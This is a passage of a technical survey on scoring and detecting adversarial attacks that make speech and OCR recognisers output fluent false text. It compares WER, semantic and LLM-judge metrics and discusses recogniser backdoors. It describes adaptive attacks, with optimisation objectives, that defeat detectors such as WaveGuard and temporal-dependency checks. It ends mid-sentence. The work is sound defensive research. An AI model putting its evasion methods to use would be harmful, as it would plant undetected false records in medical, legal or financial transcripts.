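WER is still used because it takes little computation, needs no second model and gives the same answer every time. It also has a clear meaning in one setting. *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions* (Kafle and Huenerfauth, 2017) explains that counting errors makes sense when a person will correct the text by typing, since the count reflects the work involved.

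Counting characters instead of words helps a little. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues, 2026) compares several measures with people's judgements of English transcripts and recommends character error rate alongside an embedding-based measure. In the bleeding example, character error rate is correctly higher for the denial (about 11%) than for the contraction (about 7%). But replacing "not" with "now" changes only one character, so an attacker who picks words that look alike can change the meaning while keeping the rate low.

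### Giving some words more weight

Kafle and Huenerfauth wanted a measure for captions that deaf and hard-of-hearing people read. They score each error by how hard the correct word is to guess and how far the wrong word is from it in meaning:

I(e) = α · E(w) + (1 − α) · D(w, e)

Here w is the correct word, e is the error, E(w) is how unpredictable w is in its sentence, D(w, e) is the distance in meaning between w and e, and α sets the balance between E(w) and D(w, e). For example, a reader can guess the missing word in "The ___ was barking at the mail-man" but not the missing date in "The meeting is scheduled on ___".

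In one example, a speaker promises to send information "to the lead recruiter for each of those teams". One caption has "relief worker" and "chains" in place of "the lead recruiter" and "teams". Another only drops small words such as "on", "we" and "of". Both have five errors in 20 words, for a WER of 25%. The new measure, on which higher is worse, gives 0.65 for the first and 0.28 for the second. In a study with 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people, participants preferred captions with better scores on the new measure when WER was equal. Their ratings also matched the new measure more closely than they matched WER.

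The unpredictability term suits attacks on dates and amounts, because these can't be recovered from context. The distance term may fail on opposites, because programs usually learn a word's meaning from the words around it, and "increase" and "decrease" appear among much the same words. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2022) counts a substitution as a tenth of an error if the two words' vectors have a similarity above 0.4. Under that rule, replacing a verb with its opposite could count as a smaller error than omitting a comma does in a strict comparison of characters.

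Other measures cover only names and technical terms. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses an entity error rate, in which a name counts as correct only if every word in it is right. This measure would count "Jerry" for "Terry" in the altered dinner invitation as an error, but not "isn't" for "is".

### Comparing whole sentences

In 2021, researchers at Facebook proposed comparing sentences as wholes. Kim, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Distance*, feed the correct transcript and the recogniser's output to RoBERTa, a language model that turns each token into a list of 768 numbers. Averaging over the tokens gives one list for each sentence, called its embedding. The measure is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

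SemDist = 1 − (e_ref · e_hyp) / (‖e_ref‖ ‖e_hyp‖)

Identical sentences score 0. For the source "This is a cat", the output "This is the cat" scores 0.0077 and "This is a cap" scores 0.0157. Both outputs have a WER of 25%.

Kim and colleagues then built three sets of transcripts that had the same WER, 7.44%, but preserved meaning to different degrees. The first was a recogniser's output for about 23,000 dictated utterances. For the second, they added the same number of errors to the correct transcript of each utterance, at random and using random words. The third had mostly harmless errors, such as two words in the wrong order or an extra "a". A program that finds names of people, places and organisations scored 0.747 on the first set, 0.590 on the second and 0.846 on the third, where 1 is perfect. Semantic Distance ranked the three sets correctly.

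This is good evidence that equal WER can hide large differences, but weaker evidence that Semantic Distance measures meaning, because a random word mid-sentence is easy to spot as out of place, whereas an attacker would choose one that fits. The effect was also much smaller on short voice commands, where random errors reduced the share of correctly recognised requests only from 94.63% to 94.28%.

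*Evaluating User Perception of Speech Recognition System Quality with Semantic Distance Metric*, a 2021 follow-up by Kim, Le and colleagues, does include an error that reverses the meaning. For "set an alarm for 7 am", the outputs "set a alarm for 7 am" and "cancel an alarm for 7 am" both have a WER of 16.7%, but their semantic distances, multiplied by 1,000 for readability, are 0.7 and 38.0. Writing "I smell hotdogs" for "I smell hot dogs" is harmless and has a distance of 0.00, but its WER is 50%. The best version of Semantic Distance had a correlation of 0.59 with 71,000 ratings by people who had heard the recordings, compared with 0.36 for WER.

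However, people in the same study found transcripts good enough up to a distance of about 50. If that scale and the alarm example use the same version of the measure, a cut-off of 50 would accept "cancel an alarm", even though Semantic Distance ranked this reversal as worse than the harmless error.

### Why a reversed sentence looks similar

An embedding mainly records what a sentence is about. "Withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" have the same topic, occur in the same kind of document and share most of their words. Averaging the token vectors dilutes the difference further, because one changed token in 20 directly affects only a twentieth of the average, although the model also adjusts the vectors of neighbouring tokens.

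Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested this on a standard collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. For each pair, a program negated one of the sentences, and Cao checked whether an embedding model placed that sentence closer to its negation or to its partner. In one pair, people rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and its partner, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. One widely used model gave the partner a similarity score of 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

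When people had rated the two original sentences as very different (0 to 0.2), the negation was closer in 99.27% of cases, averaged over the models. This is hardly a problem, since a sentence and its negation at least share a subject. But the negation was still closer in 51.57% of cases when people had rated the sentences as roughly equivalent (0.6 to 0.8), and in almost a quarter of cases when they had rated them as near-paraphrases (0.8 to 1). Cao observes that the human rating scale gives higher scores to sentences that share a topic, so models can do well on it without learning much about negation.

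Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a check that a working software system used to decide whether a rewritten instruction kept its meaning. The check raised an alarm if the cosine similarity between the original and the rewrite fell below 0.60. It raised no alarm for any of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning. "Withhold the study drug" rewritten as "administer the study drug" had a similarity of 0.9608, and the lowest score among the 56 was 0.832, well above the cut-off. The check did worst on changed quantities and on "must" weakened to "should", and somewhat better on plain negation.

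Frias also found some evidence that embeddings can distinguish reversals from faithful paraphrases. Similarity scores depend strongly on shared wording, and a reversal usually changes only a word or two, while a faithful paraphrase replaces nearly all of them. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best models scored the paraphrase as closer in meaning than the reversal 79% to 90% of the time. The test sets had only ten pairs of each kind, and a single author wrote and labelled the material within one project.

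Transcripts are closer to this favourable case than rewritten instructions are, since a correct transcript and a slightly wrong one share most of their words. But harmless errors often occur together, as when a recogniser drops every "um" and contracts every "it is", while a planted reversal of meaning may be the only change in a transcript. Metrics based on the amount of changed wording, such as WER, will then give the reversal a better score than the harmless errors.

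Training can reduce the problem. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) further trained an existing measure of text quality on negated sentences. The new version did far better on negation and about as well as before on other changes, so it would still fail to detect a date altered by an attacker.

### What two clinicians counted as harmful

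Ellis and colleagues compared these measures with doctors' judgements, using 42 conversations in English. Half were real telephone calls in which an automated agent checked on patients after cataract surgery, transcribed by Google's Chirp. The other half were mock general practice consultations, transcribed by Deepgram's Nova-3. The researchers selected 298 patient utterances that the recognisers had got wrong. They deliberately included many that were badly transcribed, so the average WER was 51%.

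Two eye doctors saw the correct and automatic transcripts of each utterance, with the preceding lines of the conversation. They judged whether someone who had only the automatic transcript would understand the patient's condition differently, and chose one of three labels: no change, a change with minimal clinical impact, or one with significant clinical impact.

Working separately, they agreed on 79% of the utterances. Because most errors were harmless, two people would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

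κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. The result was 0.54, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 54% of the utterances. Most disputes were over whether an error was harmless or minimal. The doctors then met and settled on a final label for each case.

The researchers tested 28 existing measures against these labels, after removing 20 utterances that differed only in filler words. The table gives the range within each family of measures, with minus signs left out. A measure unrelated to the labels would have a rank correlation of 0. The score gap is the difference between the average scores of harmless and significant errors.

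| Family | Rank correlation with the labels | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| Edit counts, such as WER | 0.21 to 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.20 |
| Overlap of short sequences, such as BLEU | 0.13 to 0.29 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| Learned measures of meaning | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.14 to 0.51 |

Ellis and colleagues conclude that the learned measures did best and the overlap measures worst. The results support the first claim, but the second is less clear because the best overlap measure had a higher correlation than any edit count. The top score, 0.42, came from a small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. That training suits the problem because "there is bleeding" does not imply "there isn't bleeding".

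That approach still fails in some cases. A doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient's answer began "Not throat" and went on to confirm a feeling in the lips, but the recogniser wrote "so" for "throat". The clinicians called the error significant, because a closing throat can be an emergency and the transcript no longer rules it out. In another conversation, a patient who was asked about nausea said "been feeling fine actually", which the recogniser transcribed as "it's sitting fine actually". The clinicians called that error harmless. The WER was 11.8% for the dangerous error and 33.3% for the harmless one, and the dangerous transcript scored better on all 28 measures. The largest implication model scored the dangerous transcript 0.97 out of 1 and the harmless one 0.04.

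The researchers chose this pair to make their point, so it shows a possible failure, not a typical one. The doctor's question matters in both cases. "Sitting fine" is harmless only as an answer about nausea, and a measure based on the patient's words alone can't take that into account.

### A language model as judge

Ellis and colleagues therefore gave the conversation to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked it for the same three labels. A program improved the instructions by testing them on 218 of the labelled cases and rewriting them based on the mistakes. It used 30 more cases to choose between versions. The largest scoring penalty was for calling a significant error harmless.

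On the remaining 50 cases, the judge matched the final label 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.816. The two doctors' original labels matched it 94% and 80% of the time.

With only fifty cases, the estimates are imprecise. The paper's 95% intervals run from 82% to 96% for the judge's accuracy and from 0.649 to 0.933 for its kappa. The interval for the less accurate doctor is 68% to 90%, so the test can't establish that the judge is better than that doctor. When the researchers ran the final instructions five times, the average kappa was 0.790, slightly below the headline kappa.

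Significant errors matter most, but the test set contains only 13 of them, along with 31 harmless and 6 minimal errors. This is the only breakdown that fits the scores published for each label. The judge and the more accurate doctor each labelled 11 of the 13 significant errors correctly, and the other doctor labelled 8 correctly. A success rate of 11 in 13 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 55% and 98%.

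The judge also gave 2 of the 31 harmless errors too high a label. False alarms like these can inflate the measured rate of a rare outcome. If an attack changed the meaning of 1% of transcripts and the judge wrongly flagged 6% of the rest, the measured rate would be about 7%. Cleaner transcripts might cause fewer false alarms than these heavily damaged ones did.

The test supports the modest claim that, on conversations like these, the judge's labels fall within the range of two specialists' labels. It provides little evidence about other fields, other languages or deliberately planted errors. The same two doctors labelled the training and test cases, which probably came from the same conversations. Both lead authors and several of their colleagues work for Ufonia, the company that runs the telephone service, so a test by outsiders would be stronger evidence.

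For *WAXAL* (2026), a collection of speech recordings, researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how well transcripts preserved meaning. On 99 samples in Akan and Amharic, its scores correlated at 0.71 with those of native speakers. Its average score was close to theirs, so it may be adequate for comparing systems, but that correlation leaves plenty of disagreement about single sentences.

Researchers can use such verdicts to calculate the share of utterances whose meaning changed. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) does this. Its language model judge evaluates each pair of texts three times in each order, because the model's answer can depend on which text comes first.

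Running a large model that often is slow and expensive. In *SITAR*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used large models only to label about 12,000 training pairs, then trained a small model to predict the score. They grade each error by its consequences. The mildest errors change the wording but not the situation, more serious ones change what the listener understands but not the intended outcome, and the worst change the outcome itself. A single wrong word can alter what somebody does, as when "depart at fifteen" becomes "depart at fifty". The worst error in a text sets the band in which the score falls, and further errors only move the score within that band. No number of trivial errors can therefore outweigh one that changes the outcome, whereas under WER they can.

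SITAR and WER ranked two recognisers in opposite order on one set of audiobook recordings. Whisper-small had a higher WER than a large Wav2Vec 2.0 model (3.97% against 2.90%) but a better SITAR score (0.105 against 0.134). The Wav2Vec 2.0 model is a CTC recogniser, so a likely explanation is that more of its errors were broken words.

In a test on 330 constructed transcripts, SITAR ranked pairs of errors in the same order as the human labels 84% of the time. Two features of the test favor SITAR. Lu and colleagues used the model's predictions to choose 30 of the 35 candidate source sentences, and they used an earlier model's label where the two annotators disagreed.

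### Negations in noisy consultations

Some errors are so important that researchers count them separately. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, took 272 simulated consultations between doctors and patients and added background noise. Whisper-large-v3 transcribed each version, and a language model turned the transcript into a structured note. Their negation error rate is

NegErr = 100/M · Σᵢ nᵢ

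where M is the number of consultations, and nᵢ is 1 if the transcript of consultation i reverses the negation of at least one medically relevant item, such as "fever" for "no fever", and 0 otherwise. The table shows percentages for clean audio and for the loudest noise they tried, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 decibels.

| Recording | WER | Negation error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.54 | 19.12 |
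| Steady background noise | 20.63 | 39.71 |
| Other people talking | 54.68 | 51.10 |

Steady noise raised the WER by only four points, but it doubled the share of consultations with a reversed negation. Other voices caused far more errors of every kind without raising that share much further. In one example, a patient said "I don't see that larger circular rash". The noisy transcript omitted "don't" and so read as a fluent report of a rash.

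Even with clean audio, 13.60% of the notes were unsafe. Mild steady noise nearly doubled that share, though it raised the WER by only 0.71 points. A language model decided which notes were unsafe by comparing them with facts that physicians had checked, so these results have the weaknesses of any automatic judge.

The negation error rate depends heavily on the length of the recording, because one reversed item marks the whole consultation as wrong. The recordings average about 11 minutes, so the rate of 39.71% can't be compared with a rate per sentence, such as the share of clips in which an attack added or removed a negation. The measure would work well for comparing two attacks on the same recordings.

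### Finding the errors that matter

A score for a whole transcript doesn't show which errors are serious. In *A Paradigm for Interpreting Metrics and Identifying Critical Errors*, Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest number of corrections that would make a transcript acceptable. The paper appeared in May 2026, but its experiments seem to be a few years older.

Suppose a speaker says "We can not sign the contract on Monday" and the recogniser writes "We can now sign a contract on a Monday". The transcript has three errors. A program corrects each one alone, then each pair, and computes the Semantic Distance from the source every time. It stops as soon as the distance falls below a threshold. If correcting "now" to "not" is enough, the transcript has one critical error. With n errors there are 2ⁿ combinations, so five errors can require 32 comparisons and twenty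 can require about a million.

To test the method, the researchers used 900 French sentences from radio and television, each with two faulty transcripts. At least five people had judged which transcript in each pair was better. Where everyone agreed, Semantic Distance matched their choice 88.8% of the time, character error rate 74.8% and WER 62.5%. WER's figure is low partly because it often scores both transcripts equally. The number of critical words matched people's choices 67.9% of the time at the best threshold, and the number of critical characters 79.4%. Turning the distance into a count made it easier to interpret but much less accurate. The results for these counts somewhat overstate their accuracy, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data.

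On average, the method picked out the kinds of words one would expect to matter. Correcting nouns, names and verbs brought the transcript closest to the source, while correcting pronouns and conjunctions hardly helped. But the method relies on a distance measure, so if "now" for "not" leaves the distance below the threshold, the program will report no critical errors. The best threshold for words was 0.024, and the distances for "cancel an alarm" and "administer the study drug" were both about 0.04, so the method might have caught those two reversals. However, the threshold and the distances come from different embedding models, whose scales don't match.

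### Measures made for attacks

Unlike people who test recognisers in general, people who test attacks know which false text the attacker wanted. The simplest measure based on this is the exact-target success rate, the share of attempts whose output equals the chosen text t'. Carlini and Wagner reported 100% by this measure, and *Counterfeit Answers* applied it to several invoice fields at once. The measure is unambiguous but strict, since an output that differs from t' by a single character counts as a failure.

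A less strict measure checks only the words the attacker meant to change. Krčo and colleagues scored their negation backdoor this way because they had no human transcripts and used another model's output as the reference, which would have added unrelated errors. The score needs a baseline because a recogniser can drop a "not" even without an attack. On the target's speech, their unaltered model scored 3.4% and the backdoored one scored 35.0%.

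A reader who sees a page full of errors will distrust all of it, so researchers should also count errors in the words that should have stayed the same. If the attack changes the model, they should test clean inputs too. *GhostWord* (2026) shows why results on both attacked and clean inputs matter. Its backdoor swaps single words when the audio contains a short sound. Defences cut the attack's success rate from 89.3% to 29.1% but raised the WER on clean speech from 21.5% to 45.0%.

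The measures can diverge widely, as in an invented example where two attacks alter the same three dictated sentences. Attack A is designed only to cause transcription errors, while Attack B is designed to change "not" to "now", "two" to "ten" and "left" to "right".

| What the doctor said | Output under attack A | Output under attack B |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is not allergic to penicillin | The pashent is not alergic to penicilin | The patient is now allergic to penicillin |
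| Give two tablets every morning | Giv two tablits every mornin | Give ten tablets every morning |
| The scan of the left knee was normal | The skan of the left nee was norml | The scan of the right nee was normal |

The sentences have 20 words in total. Attack A gets nine of them wrong and attack B gets four wrong.

| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| WER | 45% | 20% |
| Sentences with a changed meaning | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
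| Exact target reached | No target | 2 of 3 |
| Edited word correct | No target | 3 of 3 |
| Errors in the words meant to stay the same | No target | 1 of 17 |
| Changed meaning and no visible error | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Attack A produces more than twice the WER of attack B, but any reader can still work out what the doctor said. Attack B does more damage to the meaning because it changes an allergy, a dose and the side of the body. Studies that rely on WER, like the one on Semantic Gambit, can't show whether their attack is more like A or B.

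The last row of the table needs a judgement of whether a reader would notice the error, which most of the measures leave out. The clinicians in *WER is Unaware* considered what would follow if nobody corrected the transcript, so a garbled drug name and a believable wrong one could both count as significant. The people who rated transcripts for Kim, Le and colleagues had separate labels for "wrong" and "nonsense", but the researchers converted the labels to numbers with nonsense as the worst. That order is reasonable for somebody giving voice commands. For a hospital or a bank that files the text without checking it, a wrong transcript that reads well may be worse than nonsense, so a study of attacks would need to count the two separately.

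## Detecting readable false output

Calculating an error rate or using a language-model judge requires a correct transcript, which people who use a recogniser in ordinary work don't have. A detector therefore has to use evidence from the text itself, the image or recording, a second recogniser's output, or the activations inside the model. The text is the easiest of these to check, but a well-chosen false word may leave no trace in it.

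### Does the text make sense?

A language model can catch some false words that a spell-checker would pass, because it estimates how likely each word is in its context. For each word w, a checker could take the most likely similar-looking alternative w' and compute

R = p(w' | context) / p(w | context)

Suppose a model gives "fired" a probability of 0.002 in "They carelessly ___ the barn" and "hired" a probability of 0.000002. The ratio is 1,000, so "hired" should be checked. In the altered NATO email, the model might give "increase" a probability of 0.4 and "decrease" 0.1, for a ratio of only 4. An alarm set at that ratio would be nearly useless because, if the model's probabilities are accurate, "decrease" is the correct word in one such sentence out of ten.

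In 2018, Song and Shmatikov wrote that they knew of no automated system that could tell whether OCR output made sense. The text their attack produces mostly reads like normal English, so a checker would have to react to single words that seem out of place. They expected such a checker to raise false alarms and to be vulnerable to adversarial attack itself. Having people check the output would defeat the purpose of OCR. They also pointed out that a changed number or date is hard to detect by any analysis of language, because the surrounding text still makes sense.

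The first part of the objection is weaker now, because current language models can follow an argument across a page. A good one would probably detect that the NATO email presents a troop reduction as proof of resolve, but it still couldn't distinguish an attack from a badly written email. The point about numbers and dates holds however good the model is, since even a perfect reader of the altered dinner invitation would have to guess the date.

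Attackers can also filter their replacements with a language model first, as Song and Shmatikov suggested. If the defender uses a similar model, most replacements that pass the attacker's filter will also pass the defender's. The check would still help somewhat by leaving the attacker with fewer usable words.

Consistency rules work better when a document states the same fact in more than one way. A calendar program would have caught "Thursday, May 18", the date Song and Shmatikov were careful to avoid. On an invoice, quantity times unit price should equal the line total, and the line totals should add up to the amount due. An attacker who wants to change $4,180 to $9,180 must then alter several numbers consistently. This is harder but still possible, as the forged cheques showed. The rules can catch readable false text as well as gibberish, but only in fields that the document repeats, and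 they also flag the sender's own arithmetic mistakes.

A simpler remedy for phrases that Whisper often hallucinates is to list them and delete them after transcription. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* notes that this method can miss hallucinations that aren't on the list and can delete words that somebody really said. Real speakers often say "thank you", for instance.

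### Rejecting noisy inputs

An input check looks for signs of tampering in the image or recording, so in principle it works equally well whether the output is gibberish or fluent. Tesseract does this crudely by rejecting poor-quality images. This hinders attacks on printed pages, but it rejected only five of the 1,920 altered word images in Song and Shmatikov's main experiment. A stricter setting would also reject old photocopies and faxes.

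Speech recognisers are less able to reject noisy input. Song and Shmatikov observe that developers build them for noisy surroundings, so they try to transcribe recordings with squeaks and hiss. Measuring the noise wouldn't help much anyway. In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) added either random noise or computed, untargeted noise to audiobook recordings, with the same limit on its peak. At one setting, the two sets of recordings had similar scores on a standard measure of speech quality, 2.97 and 2.85, compared with 4.64 for the clean recordings. But Whisper's word error rate was 5.51% with the random noise and 76.78% with the computed noise.

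### Comparing half a recording with the whole

Another approach is to have the recogniser read the same input twice under slightly different conditions and compare the results. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed an early version for speech in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*. Their program transcribes the whole recording, then the first half alone, and checks whether the second transcript matches the beginning of the first. For an ordinary recording, it usually does. In one example, the speaker says "then good bye said the rats and they went home", and the first half alone comes out as "then good bye said the raps". With adversarial noise added, the full recording came out as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but its first half came out as "he goes cancer". The noise had been computed for the full recording and stopped working when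 half the recording was missing.

Yang and colleagues tested this on DeepSpeech with Carlini and Wagner's attack. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen altered recording looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on audiobook recordings, using 50 recordings from each.

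Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat the test by computing noise designed to make the whole recording transcribe as the false sentence and the first half transcribe as that sentence's opening words. The AUC fell to 0.607 when the test also used the first half. When the test cut the recording at a random point, the AUC was 0.889, or 0.785 if the attacker had prepared for three different cuts. They concluded that the randomised test remained effective against these attacks.

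*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) overturned that conclusion. The paper questioned the result because Yang and colleagues had put no limit on the noise, and an attacker who can add unlimited noise should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the speaker. It computed noise that worked on the first quarter, half and three quarters of the recording and on the whole recording at once. This noise produced the chosen sentence and passed the randomised test every time. Its median peak rose only from 41 to 46, on a scale with 65,536 steps.

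The test may miss a one-word change even when the attacker has not prepared for it. Yang and colleagues used only target phrases unrelated to the recording. If an attack only changes "can't" to "can", the two readings may differ by about one word, no more than they did in the clean example with "rats" and "raps".

### Reading again after processing

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, kept the whole recording but changed its sound before the second reading. Write g for the processing and f for the recogniser. Their detector raises an alarm if

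CER(f(x), f(g(x))) > s

where CER is the share of characters that differ and s is a limit set in advance. The processing doesn't have to bring back what the speaker said, because a detector only needs the two readings to disagree.

They tried five kinds of processing on 100 Common Voice recordings. The three simple ones were lowering the sampling rate, storing each sample with fewer bits, and filtering out high and low frequencies. The other two reduce the sound to a compact description of speech and rebuild it from that. One uses a mel spectrogram, which records the strength of the sound in 80 frequency bands spaced roughly as the ear hears them. The other uses linear predictive coding, which records the settings of a filter that imitates the human vocal tract.

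The detector worked better on fluent false text than on untargeted errors. It classified 95% to 100% of recordings correctly when the attack had planted a chosen phrase, such as "browse to evil dot com", and 83% to 92% when the attack used one fixed noise meant only to cause errors. Hussain and colleagues explain that the untargeted noise only distorts the original transcript, whereas a planted phrase has almost nothing in common with it.

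This also means the test can miss small changes that alter the meaning. "The patient can take penicillin" and "the patient can't take penicillin" differ by two characters out of 33, or 6%. In the full NATO email, the altered letters make up only about 0.4% of the characters. Harmless slips after processing can be just as large. In one published transcript, "what you're talking about" came back as "what you' talking about", which is also two characters short. A limit low enough to catch the penicillin error would also catch many slips like that one. It might be better to ignore the total number of differing characters and raise an alarm whenever the two readings disagree about a number, a name or a negation, but Hussain and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

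They did test an attacker who knows about the second reading. This attacker looks for noise δ that minimises

c · ‖δ‖² + loss(f(x + δ), t') + loss(f(g(x + δ)), t')

so that the recogniser returns the false text t' both before and after processing. The table compares the detector's accuracy on DeepSpeech with and without this change. Guessing gives 50%. The last column gives the peak of the adapted noise relative to the speech, which was −45.3 dB when there was no detector to evade.

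| Processing | Accuracy, ordinary attack (%) | Accuracy, adapted attack (%) | Adapted noise (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 100 | 50.0 | −32.7 |
| Fewer bits per sample | 98.5 | 50.0 | −36.7 |
| Filtering | 99.5 | 50.0 | −44.1 |
| Mel spectrogram | 100 | 95.5 | −29.4 |
| Mel spectrogram, louder noise allowed | – | 50.0 | −15.1 |
| Linear predictive coding | 100 | 86.0 | −29.4 |
| Linear predictive coding, louder noise allowed | – | 50.0 | −16.7 |

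The simple kinds of processing failed. The altered recordings became more stable than clean ones, with AUCs between 0.11 and 0.45, because the attacker had optimised them to give the same text before and after processing. The two speech-based descriptions kept working until the noise peaked at about a sixth of the speech's peak amplitude, which listeners would easily hear. They still do not guarantee protection against attacks that add no noise. The altered voices made by Liao and colleagues gave a word error rate of 57.03% even after WaveGuard's processing.

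Prescott and colleagues found a similar pattern with neural codecs, networks that compress speech by replacing each short stretch with the closest entries in learned lists of sounds. They used the codecs to clean up recordings before transcribing them once, but a detector could use the same processing to produce a second transcript. Against untargeted noise designed without accounting for the codec, the best codec cut Whisper's word error rate from 38.46% to 8.94%, while MP3 compression cut it only to 19.59%.

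A standard adaptive attack at a higher noise limit left the word error rate at about 7%, so the codecs seemed to withstand an informed attacker as well, but that attack was weak. A codec chooses the closest entry, so tiny changes to the sound usually don't change the choice, which leaves the attacker no gradient to follow. The standard attack gets around this by treating the codec as if it passed the sound through unchanged. Prescott and colleagues instead replaced the choice with a weighted average while computing the noise. They weighted each entry at distance d in proportion to exp(−d²/τ) and lowered τ step by step until the average was close to a real choice. The resulting noise did much more damage on the real codec, especially at the settings that had looked safest. They left targeted attacks for later work.

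The same idea is used in verifying a speaker's identity, where *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) describes the leading detector as one that compares the system's score before and after cleaning the audio. For printed text, detection depends heavily on the choice of processing. In the watermark experiments, a second reading after a median filter would have exposed nearly all the planted text, while one after heavy JPEG compression would have missed it in more than half of the images.

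### Asking a second recogniser

A second recogniser with a different design can provide the second reading. Attacks that plant a chosen text usually transfer poorly between models, so the second recogniser will probably not return the planted text. If Tesseract returns "decrease" and another program returns "increase", someone can check the page. Any disagreement is a warning, even if the second program is also wrong, so this check can catch both gibberish and readable false text.

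Differences in how programs prepare the image may protect against adversarial inputs, as may differences in the recogniser. OCRopus has a network much like Tesseract's, but it resisted Song and Shmatikov's images because of its conversion to black and white.

The two programs can still agree on the same false text. They may share a weakness, as Tesseract apparently did with another model when it returned the attackers' chosen character in about a fifth of the watermark images made for that model. They may both be fine-tuned from the same public model. Two vision-language models may also change a rare but real word to the same common one. Attacks that aim only to cause errors are less likely to produce this agreement. Liao and colleagues' recordings, for example, caused errors in recognisers of quite different designs, but nothing in the attack made those errors match.

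An attacker who has both models can compute one perturbation for the pair. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* suggests how well this might work, with attacks on three defences that combine several image classifiers. In one defence, three networks with different numerical precision vote on the label. The attack treated the average of their probabilities as a single model and reduced accuracy to 1.5%. Attacks reduced the accuracy of another combination from 48% to 0%, and of the third to below 5%. These results probably overstate the danger for text, because the classifiers had only ten labels, any wrong label counted as a success, and the attacker needed at most a majority of the votes. Making two recognisers return the same false sentence is harder. The paper leaves as an exercise for the reader whether it would help to reject every input on which the combined classifiers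 don't fully agree.

Recognisers disagree even about unaltered documents, so comparing their outputs raises false alarms. If two programs each misread 2% of words, independently, they will agree on every word of a 100-word page only about 2% of the time, since 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018. Comparing only five decisive words still raises a false alarm on 18% of unaltered pages, though this falls to 1% if the error rate is 0.1% per word. Agreement is therefore a practical check for clean print and short fields, but a poor one for noisy speech.

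### Looking inside the recogniser

A recogniser's internal activations might show that it is inventing text even when the text looks fine. Aparin and colleagues investigated this in Whisper, using recordings without speech. Whisper's built-in filter discards a segment only if the model puts the probability of "no speech" above 0.6 and the average log-probability of the segment's tokens is below −1 (a typical token probability of about 37%). Invented text often passes this filter because Whisper writes it with high confidence.

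Aparin and colleagues passed the activations of Whisper's audio encoder, which processes the sound before any text exists, through a sparse autoencoder. This network re-expresses each set of activations using a small number of active features. In Whisper-small, it turns 768 numbers into 6,144 features and keeps 50 of them active at a time. A simple classifier then used the features to predict whether a clip would get past Whisper's filter. Its AUC on new clips, averaged over the encoder's layers, was 0.74 for the small model and 0.80 for large-v3. Deeper layers gave better predictions. This is evidence that the problem starts before the decoder writes anything, but an AUC of 0.80 is modest for a detector.

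They had more success changing the activations than reading them. They shifted 25 features in the small model and 10 in large-v3 away from the values associated with invented text. The table gives the results in percent.

| | Small, before | Small, after | Large-v3, before | Large-v3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-speech clips counted as hallucinations | 72.63 | 14.11 | 86.88 | 27.33 |
| Word error rate, clear English audiobooks | 3.50 | 4.45 | 2.11 | 3.70 |
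| Word error rate, harder English audiobooks | 10.28 | 11.34 | 4.02 | 7.58 |
| Character error rate, one set of Chinese recordings | 21.96 | 79.01 | 9.29 | 59.92 |

The method ruined Chinese transcription, probably because the autoencoder had never seen Chinese speech during training. The first row also needs care, because Aparin and colleagues counted every clip that got past Whisper's filter as a hallucination without reading the text.

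*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* edits the decoder instead. Averaged across the models and test sets, the share of non-speech clips that produced text fell from 31.31% to 2.44% when the edit was always on, and to 3.74% when it applied only to clips that Whisper had already rated as likely to contain no speech. However, the edit sometimes makes Whisper discard real speech. The selective version discarded 0.41% to 9.97% of spoken recordings, depending on the model and test set. A discarded sentence can mislead as much as an invented one, so the paper suggests keeping uncertain segments and flagging them for another transcription or a human check.

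None of this work involved false text chosen by an attacker. The invented sentences came from recordings in which nobody spoke. A recording in which noise turns "can't" into "can" is full of speech, so there is no obvious reason to expect a classifier trained to recognise misleading silence and street noise to flag it.

Someone could train a classifier on attacked recordings instead, but an informed attacker has an answer to that too. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes it for an image classifier with a built-in detector. The attacker takes a genuine image x* of the desired class and alters the original until its internal features Φ match:

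minimise ‖Φ(x') − Φ(x*)‖²

A detector that uses those features then gets the same input as it would for a genuine image. The attack succeeded every time. For speech, x* could be a real recording of somebody saying "can", although matching a whole sentence position by position would be harder than matching one picture.

### Why most alarms would be false

Detection studies usually test equal numbers of attacked and clean inputs. In real use, attacks are presumably rare, which changes what an alarm means. Take a detector that catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean documents, and suppose that one document in 10,000 is attacked. The probability that an alarm is right is

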